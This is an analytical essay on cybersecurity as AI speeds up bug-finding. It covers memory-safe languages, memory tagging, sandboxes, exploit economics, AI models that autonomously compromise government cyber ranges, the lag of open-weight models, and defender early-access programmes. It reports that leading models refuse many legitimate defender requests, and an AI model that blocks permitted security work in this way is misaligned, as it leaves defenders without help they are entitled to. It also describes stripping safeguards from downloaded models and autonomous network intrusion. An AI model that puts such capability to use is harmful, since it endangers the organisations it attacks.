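Google achieved most of this without rewriting Android's old code. Google (2024) argues that vulnerabilities have a half-life because people gradually find and fix them. It cites a large 2022 study that found the vast majority of vulnerabilities in new or recently changed code. SecurityWeek quotes the company's conclusion that existing vulnerabilities decrease exponentially once developers "turn off the tap of new vulnerabilities".

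If bugs have a half-life of two years, code that nobody has changed for ten years has 1/32 as many bugs per line as when it was new. Rewriting a million lines of it would remove far fewer bugs than writing the next million lines in Rust would prevent. In the stock model, writing new code in Rust cuts the number of memory errors that programmers add almost to zero while defenders keep removing the old ones.

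However, a half-life can only describe bugs that somebody has found. Bugs that are very hard to find may last much longer, and AI search is now uncovering some of them. LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* (2026) describes three serious Linux bugs that people found with AI tools within about two weeks in the spring. They affected versions going back to 4.14, released in 2017. Such cases are consistent with a two-year half-life, under which about one bug in a thousand survives for 20 years. A large program that has had thousands of bugs should contain a few that old. But if old bugs keep turning up in large numbers, the decay must be slower than Google's argument assumes.

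AI search can speed up the decay of old bugs on some machines while exposing old code on others. If it shortened the bugs' half-life from two years to six months, only about 2% of them would remain after three years, instead of 35%. Owners of phones that get regular updates would benefit, but phones that no longer get updates would become easier to attack.

Faster vulnerability discovery also weakens the case for leaving old code alone, because an AI agent can now read in an afternoon a neglected image parser that an attacker used to need months to study. The code most worth replacing handles data from untrusted sources. Google has already replaced Chrome's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON with Rust versions.

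Writing new code in Rust seems to save Google time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These savings may not apply to a company whose programmers would first have to learn Rust, or whose C++ code is hard to connect to Rust.

### Greg Kroah-Hartman's case for Rust in Linux

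Linux is a harder test than Android's newer components because nearly all of its kernel is written in C. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, made the case for Rust at a conference in Utrecht in May 2026. According to It's FOSS's *Rust Could Eliminate 80% of Linux Kernel CVEs!* (2026), he thinks a Rust feature still in development could prevent about 80% of the kernel's CVE entries. He is well placed to make this estimate, having reviewed every kernel security bug since the project formed its security team in 2005.

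His argument goes beyond memory errors. The kernel should treat any data it receives from an ordinary program or a device as possibly hostile, but C has no reliable way to make programmers check it. The new feature would label such data as untrusted so that the compiler could reject code that used it without a check, although the compiler couldn't verify that the check was the right one.

The 80% is also a forecast for code that uses the feature, and most of the kernel can't use it without being rewritten. If a tenth of the kernel used it and bugs were evenly spread, the reduction would be 8%. Many of the prevented entries would also describe minor bugs.

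Early results are encouraging but inconclusive. In December 2025, the kernel got its first CVE entry for Rust code. LWN's *Quotes of the week* includes Kroah-Hartman's remark that the bug only caused a crash, and that the kernel team issued 159 entries for C code the same day. These counts don't show how much safer Rust is, because the kernel contained very little of it. In *CVEs for experimental (rust) code ?* (2025), a comment posted under his username, gregkh, Kroah-Hartman guessed that there had been few Rust entries because few people were using the code.

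The best-known objection to Rust in Linux is that mixing two languages would make the kernel harder to maintain, as Christoph Hellwig, a long-standing kernel maintainer, argued in early 2025. This matters more now that maintainers are struggling with AI-written reports and patches. If Rust prevents as many bugs as Kroah-Hartman expects, it would eventually reduce that workload, but maintainers would have to take on the extra work first.

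### Translating and verifying old code

AI could make rewriting old C code much cheaper. Simple programs for translating C into Rust have existed for years, but they keep the structure of the C code and put most of the result in unsafe sections, so it is little safer than the original. In 2024, DARPA announced TRACTOR, a programme to develop automatic translation into the kind of Rust that a skilled programmer would write.

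C code is hard to translate into a memory-safe language mainly because it doesn't record which part of a program owns each piece of data, so the translator has to work it out. A language model can write a version, read the compiler errors and revise the code until it compiles. Memory safety is then easy to check, provided the model doesn't hide problems in sections marked unsafe. Checking that the new program does the same thing as the old one is much harder, since tests cover only the situations somebody thought of.

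Even a perfect translation into a memory-safe language would keep every logic error in the original program. Mistakes in the translation could add new errors, and the program would then lose some of the benefit of years of repairs. Translation therefore makes most sense for code that has many memory errors, has good tests, and is easy for outsiders to reach.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program matches a precise description of what it should do. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, which researchers first verified in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work. At that rate, Linux's 40 million lines would take 80,000 person-years. Developers have so far mostly verified small components with clear rules, such as some of the encryption code in Firefox.

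Language models suit this work because a computer can check every step of a proof they write, so a mistake wastes time but can't make a false proof pass. Their help could make verification practical for much larger programs. But a proof shows only that a program matches its description. If the description doesn't rule out a harmful behavior, or the hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumes, an attacker may still get in.

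### Memory tagging, sandboxes and separated privileges

Most old code will stay in C and C++ for years, so developers also harden it to make its bugs less useful to attackers. In October, such hardening blocked most of the published PHP exploits.

Memory tagging makes the hardware check each use of memory. When a program asks for space, the system labels that space with a secret tag, and the program must present the same tag to use it. In the party example, the guest list and the data next to it would have different tags, so a request for the sixth guest would crash the program. If the program deleted the list, the system would change the tag before reusing the space, and the old address would stop working. The underlying technology, from chip designer Arm, has 16 possible tags. An attacker who guesses at random succeeds at most about one time in 16, and a wrong guess causes a crash that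 somebody may notice. An exploit that needs three correct guesses would work about one time in 4,096.

Attackers therefore try to learn the tags instead of guessing them. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a version of tagging that the company introduced in 2025, which also protects the tags. Apple spent five years on it and gave up some chip area and speed. The system checks every access immediately, because a delayed check would give attackers time to act. It protects the kernel and more than 70 other parts of the iPhone's software.

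Apple's attack team tried to adapt real exploits from earlier spyware to the new system. Attackers can usually replace a patched memory error with another one, but the team couldn't repair any of these exploits that way because too many of the steps no longer worked. A few errors still get through, such as an overflow that stays within a single block of memory, where everything has the same tag, but Apple calls these extremely rare. Apple was judging its own product, and its team could test only the methods it knew or could think of.

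Sandboxes limit what a program can do after an attacker has taken it over. A browser runs the code that draws web pages in a process that can't open the user's files or start other programs itself. That process must request these actions from a more trusted part of the browser, which can deny them. An attacker who has taken over the process needs another bug to escape the sandbox, which is one reason XBOW's Chrome exploit used three bugs.

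Chrome's developers use the "Rule of 2" to decide where protection is needed. Under this rule, a component shouldn't combine all three of untrusted input, a language without memory safety, and high privileges. A PNG reader written in Rust satisfies the rule without its own sandbox, which would take extra memory and time.

A sandbox depends on the kernel underneath it, so an attacker can use a kernel bug to escape the sandbox. This is why GPT-6 Cyber's Linux exploits are worrying. However, browsers block many of the requests that a sandboxed process could make to the kernel, so an attacker inside a browser's sandbox probably couldn't reach most of the bugs those exploits use.

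Separating privileges applies the same idea to the design of a whole system. The accounting firm's file-sharing program could have received uploads in one process and kept the administrator's password out of that process's reach. The attacker could still have used the bug to get in, but would have needed another bug to copy the password. Apple separates privileges even within the kernel, the core of its operating system. On recent chips, according to Apple, a small monitor controls the map of the computer's memory and doesn't depend on the rest of the kernel being secure. An attacker who takes over the kernel therefore can't freely change that map.

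### Tests by AI-assisted researchers in 2026

In May 2026, Calif, the company that exploited the PHP bugs, announced the first public exploit of the Mac's kernel to survive Apple's memory tagging. It had found the two bugs on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and helped throughout the exploit's development. The bugs were quick to find because they belonged to known types, but getting past the tagging took human experts. Calif says this would have been tricky for the model alone, but AI companies have since released stronger models.

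The exploit let anyone with an ordinary account on the Mac take full control of it, so a remote attacker would first have needed some other way to get access to the machine. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* reports that Apple's fixes were available in macOS 26.6 by July, less than three months after the exploit was ready. By then, Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March.

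Calif's success is consistent with Apple's own tests, which showed that old exploits couldn't be made to work again by swapping in new bugs, because Calif started again with different bugs and a different approach. But a few specialists needed only six days to get past a defence that Apple had spent five years building, so it may create less extra work for attackers than Apple hoped.

Calif moved on to the iPhone in October. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) lists several demonstrations at the Hexacon conference in Paris, including an attack through the messaging app Signal that needed one click from the user. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) describes another, a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro, which removed Apple's restrictions on what the phone's software can do. The jailbreak survived a restart, which nobody had publicly managed on current hardware since iOS 9 in 2015. Such an attack has to escape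 a sandbox, take over the kernel and defeat hardware checks on the addresses that tell a program which code to run next. AI models, including some of Anthropic's, helped the team study Apple's software and find bugs.

iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that the jailbreak had beaten memory tagging too, and that Apple soon released an update that interfered with it. But on November 4, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) described a jailbreak, apparently the same one, that persisted after an update to iOS 27.2 and with Lockdown Mode on, an optional setting for people at high risk from spyware. Both reports could be right if the update stopped new break-ins but left the intruder's changes on phones already under their control. The jailbreak would then provide access that lasts after the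 patch, on one of the most heavily protected consumer devices.

Few attackers have Calif's skills, and public jailbreaks suggest that hardening still holds most people back. TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* describes one released in August 2026, and Bada (2026) notes in *La renaissance du jailbreak* that it works only on a few older iPhones. But public releases are a poor guide to what governments and spyware companies have, because a working iPhone exploit is worth far more to them if it stays secret.

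### Bugs that these defences don't stop

Memory-safe programs can still have flaws that let attackers in. Log4Shell, for example, was a bug in software written in Java, a memory-safe language. The AI-developed zero-day that Google caught in May 2026 exploited a logic flaw, so neither Rust nor memory tagging would have stopped it.

Even Apple's best-protected servers have had a bug of this sort. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. With such a flaw, a request for one file can lead to a file somewhere else. Apple paid $150,000 for the report, so it evidently took the bug seriously.

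Memory-safe languages and hardening do less against misconfiguration than against logic errors. If the accounting firm gives every employee an administrator's account, the separation between accounts protects nothing. Sandboxes and separated privileges can limit the damage from a logic error, but only if somebody has set the permissions correctly.

If memory errors become scarce, attackers will probably use more logic errors, as the rise in Android's other bugs suggests. Defenders would still gain something. Vander Stoep points out that memory errors are unusually powerful because attackers can combine them to get past other protections. A logic error usually lets an attacker do only what the affected part of the program could already do.

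Hardware defences also arrive slowly, because people have to buy new devices. Apple's memory tagging needs an A19 or M5 chip, which first appeared in 2025, and no update can add it to an older phone. Chips can also contain permanent bugs. *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one in the startup code of iPhones from 2018 and 2019. Apple can't change that code after it makes the chip, so the bug will last as long as the phones do. An attacker has to connect to the phone by USB, so the bug is useful to somebody who has seized or stolen the phone but not to a remote attacker.

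## Whether an attacker can keep a lead in finding bugs

Memory-safe languages and hardening make exploits scarcer, but an attacker who can replace each lost exploit may need only a few to keep access for years. Premise 6, that no attacker keeps a lasting lead in finding bugs, would rule this out.

### Replacing lost exploits

A rule from the study of queues, known as Little's law, gives the number of exploits such an attacker holds. If 30 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for 20 minutes, the shop contains 10 customers on average. Exploits follow the same rule:

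exploits in hand = rate of finding × average life

An attacker who finds two exploits a year, each lasting the 6.9 years that RAND estimated, holds about 14 at a time, as does one who finds twenty a year that each last 0.69 years.

| Exploits found per year | Each lasts 6.9 years | Each lasts 0.69 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 in hand | 1.4 in hand |
| 20 | 138 in hand | 14 in hand |

Tools that make both sides ten times faster could therefore leave the attacker's stock at 14 bugs. If defenders then clear out the old bugs, the attacker's finds fall back towards two a year and the stock shrinks to 1.4. But if the attacker has a lead, with a model that finds bugs nobody else's can, each bug stays secret as long as before, and finding twenty a year eventually builds the stock up to 138.

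The rule gives only an average. Suppose one exploit in 14 works against the attacker's target. An attacker with 14 exploits then has one that works on average, but has none about 37% of the time if the attacker finds and loses exploits at random. When that happens, an attacker who finds two exploits a year waits an average of seven years for another usable one, while an attacker who finds twenty a year waits about eight months. Frequent short periods of access may be worth more than rare long ones, because an intruder needs only one to establish a foothold.

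The rule also treats all exploits as equally valuable, although a spy who wants to read one bank's email has no use for an exploit in software the bank doesn't run. And it leaves out the risk that someone will notice an exploit each time it is used. A criminal who uses one against a thousand companies shortens its life. An attacker can also lose many exploits at once, for example when a new AI model lets defenders find half of the attacker's stock in a week.

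At the $40,000 XBOW spent on its Chrome exploit, twenty replacements a year would cost $800,000, plus preparation. An intelligence agency could easily afford that, but most criminals couldn't.

An attacker can also replace exploits more cheaply, without any lead in finding bugs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download. The model took Firefox security fixes whose code Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who repeated this for every release could keep replacing exploits without finding an unknown bug. But each exploit would stop working on a user's computer once the update arrived, and the attacker would have to get the user to visit their website before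 then.

### A break-in for $168

The best evidence that an attacker could get into a network on demand comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have since compromised its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers didn't plant a way in.

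The fictional company in Zero Energy does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the company's network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but had no account on it. Its goal was to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

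Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only that goal. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
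|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to go unbeaten for a lot longer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. XBOW had used that model, with expert guidance, for its Chrome exploit only four months earlier.

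The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The models ran without the safeguards that limit what the public can do with them. The range's misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. One of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. But AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

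Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. Its computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms. In a real company, somebody might notice an intruder who spends 15 hours running experiments. Suppose a security team stops nine attempts out of ten. An attacker who would accept any victim could try ten such companies for about $1,680 and have a 65% chance of getting into at least one. An attacker who wants one particular company is worse off, because after the first failed attempt its staff know somebody is trying to get in.

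Zero Energy also differs from most real networks, which rely on cloud services and contain real users and years of forgotten equipment. Cloud services may be harder to attack than a company's own servers, but forgotten equipment is usually easier, so it's unclear whether a typical company would do better or worse than Zero Energy.

The results don't directly show that a model can replace a lost route, because AISI ran each model against the same network. Testing this would mean closing the route the model had used, running the model again, and repeating this until the model failed. Twelve successes would still be surprising if the model depended on luck, because a model that succeeded less than about 78% of the time would have had less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

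AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, either find zero-days and write working exploits for them in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability. The first would matter more for replacing exploits, since an attacker could keep finding new ways into well-maintained products.

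In a separate test, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model on 226 challenges built on real systems. Solving a challenge meant compromising a current, commonly used system under controlled conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same year, solved 34 (15%). This suggests that any attacker who got the newer model first would have a substantial lead.

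A newer model doesn't always give an attacker a lead. When Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the older GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities, according to *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Anyone who had searched the same products with GPT-5.5 could have known about those bugs.

### How far behind downloadable models are

Most attackers can't use the best models freely, because AI companies run them on their own computers, refuse some requests and watch for misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it without such supervision. The maker can't withdraw copies already downloaded.

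The time it takes open-weight models to catch up is therefore a rough measure of the lead that AI companies can give defenders. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 162 and 165 in April. The best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

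Other estimates are lower. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack, though AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used few ranges. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that put the lag at 5.7 months. The study also found that the length of hacking tasks models could do had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models were about one doubling behind.

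The lag in general ability is now shorter. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on December 3. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figure, because models with similar general scores can differ greatly in hacking skill, but it suggests that the cybersecurity lag could shrink further.

Six or seven months is enough for some repairs and too little for others. Suppose a defender finds a bug on the day a closed model comes out, and an open-weight model becomes able to find it after the lag. Suppose also that half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the patch every 30 days. This share of machines is still vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives:

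| Lag | Fix takes 30 days | Fix takes 90 days | Fix takes 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 13% | 50% | 100% |
| 200 days | 2% | 8% | 31% |

If the lag fell to 90 days, a maker that took 90 days to fix a bug would release the patch just as open-weight models became able to find the bug. Many open-source projects take longer. Most of the bugs that Project Glasswing had reported by May still had no known patch five months later. The table also optimistically assumes that a defender finds every bug on the first day.

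The lag also overstates the protection because some attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models. The NCSC says attackers also buy access to models from illegal resellers. A government could train its own model, or steal one, and nobody outside would know how good it was. Epoch AI and AISI measure only the models they can test, so their figures don't rule out an attacker with a secret lead.

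### What happened when open-weight models caught up

In October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that open-weight models had reached the level of Mythos Preview without the disaster some people had predicted. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of serious harm. But GLM-5.3 was still slightly weaker than Mythos Preview by Epoch AI's scores, so those predictions had only been partly tested.

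Lambert became less sure within weeks, after a run of serious disclosures that included the PHP bugs. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly change in how people maintain software. He also thinks open-weight models give some balance between attack and defence, because defenders can use them too.

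In September and again in early November, British officials said that the record number of patches had not yet come with a matching rise in attacks or exploitation. The NCSC then reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Cheap open-weight models had helped lower attackers' costs. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

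These attackers didn't have a lead in finding bugs and didn't need one. Attackers can keep their access to victims who patch late or use weak passwords, whether or not premise 6 is true. The premise matters most for organisations that patch quickly, because an attacker has to keep finding new bugs to stay ahead of them.

### Early access for defenders

AI companies try to use the lag by giving their best models to defenders first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 new partners would join the original 50 or so. The new partners are in more than 15 countries, and many supply power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

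Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release the models without effective safeguards. Its plan was for defenders to find and fix the most dangerous bugs before then. It also wanted to move its support from finding bugs towards fixing them and getting the patches to users.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should reach defenders broadly but depend on trust, checks and safeguards. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the resulting programme as more open than Anthropic's, though still controlled. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. SecurityBrief Asia reports OpenAI's claim that the model had found more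 than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of a well-known operating system. Admitting more defenders helps find more bugs, but it also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal or obtain by deception.

Money is another barrier. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. The commitment doesn't pay for an engineer to install the patches, because it consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes.

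Most defenders are still outside these programmes. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but by June it had announced only about 200 partners. That number understates the programme's reach, because one partner's fix can protect millions of customers. The software company in the accounting firm example would gain less, because it is too small to be an obvious choice for Glasswing. Yet an attacker who wants its customers' financial records has a good reason to study its program.

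The safeguards on the public versions can also block defenders who have to use them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. David Bianco of the security company Cisco Talos argues in *The safety penalty* (2026) that such restrictions slow down the response to an attack, while attackers work without them. Open-weight models can fill part of this gap, but they give defenders no head start.

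### Advantages that don't depend on the model

If both sides had the same model on the same day, defenders would still have some advantages. A software maker has its own source code, design documents and tests. Attackers can read the code of open-source programs, but for other programs they have to study the finished product or, like the BRICKSTORM spies, steal the code. The maker can also search a program for bugs before releasing it, when nobody outside can attack it. And it can remove a bug for every customer with one fix, which takes effect immediately if the maker hosts the software.

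A software maker that searches its program before release finds only the bugs that existing tools can find, so it has to repeat the search with each new model for as long as people use the program.

Attackers need only one working route, while defenders have to protect all of them. Attackers also choose the target, the time and the software to study, and they can keep the bugs they find secret. Defenders have to tell customers that a patch exists, which gives attackers a clue about the bug it fixes.

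An attacker can gain a lead without a better model by choosing a target that its maker has spent little on checking. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units in which models process text, improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no particular skill to get this improvement. An attacker can therefore spend $10,000 of computing on one obscure program whose maker has spent $100 checking it. No attacker could do this for all software, and companies like Google can outspend almost anybody on their own products, but they don't make most software.

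Defenders also have to be more careful with AI than attackers do, which puts them at a disadvantage even if they have the better model. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital whose agent wrongly disconnects a server may harm patients. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar warning from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. He thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-assisted attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

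### Whether the risky period ends

deSouza, the Google executive who expects a risky period before AI makes code harder to exploit, predicted in April that cheaper exploits would lead attackers who used to save them for special targets to use them in mass campaigns. He also considers it inevitable that the most capable models will reach a wider public. Most organisations already couldn't fix every vulnerability in their systems, and his main concern is the number of exploits they will face at once.

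His argument leads to a plausible outcome in which makers use AI to clear out old bugs, check new code before release and replace the most troublesome parts. Attackers then have to spend far more to find each exploit, and lose it sooner. Anthropic similarly hopes to give defenders a permanent advantage. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, growing investment by both sides also eventually favours the defender.

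The risky period might never end, though, because each new model can start another one before defenders have patched the bugs that the previous model revealed. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months and reveals 100 more bugs in a product, and that finding each bug, fixing it and installing the patch takes nine months. That makes 200 bugs a year, each open for three quarters of a year, so by Little's law an average of 150 are open at any time.

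Faster repair could break this cycle. If the whole process took one month, about 17 of the bugs would be open at a time. The cycle could also break if each generation revealed fewer bugs than the last. If the numbers went 100, 50, 25 and so on, the total would never exceed 200, and the product would eventually become safe from this kind of search. Mozilla's argument that bugs are finite and understandable implies this outcome. But GPT-6 Cyber still found dozens of serious bugs in Firefox after months of AI searches, and programmers keep adding new code that the next model can search.

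Both changes would help some products more than others. A browser maker that gets new models early and updates its users automatically could reduce each risky period to a few weeks. An attacker with a better model might still get in during those weeks, or find a bug that the maker's model missed, but would have to keep paying for new exploits. For a firewall whose owners install patches by hand twice a year, each new model could reveal more bugs before the owners have fixed the last ones. An attacker could then get back in with a model only somewhat newer than the firewall's last update, even without a secret or lasting lead.
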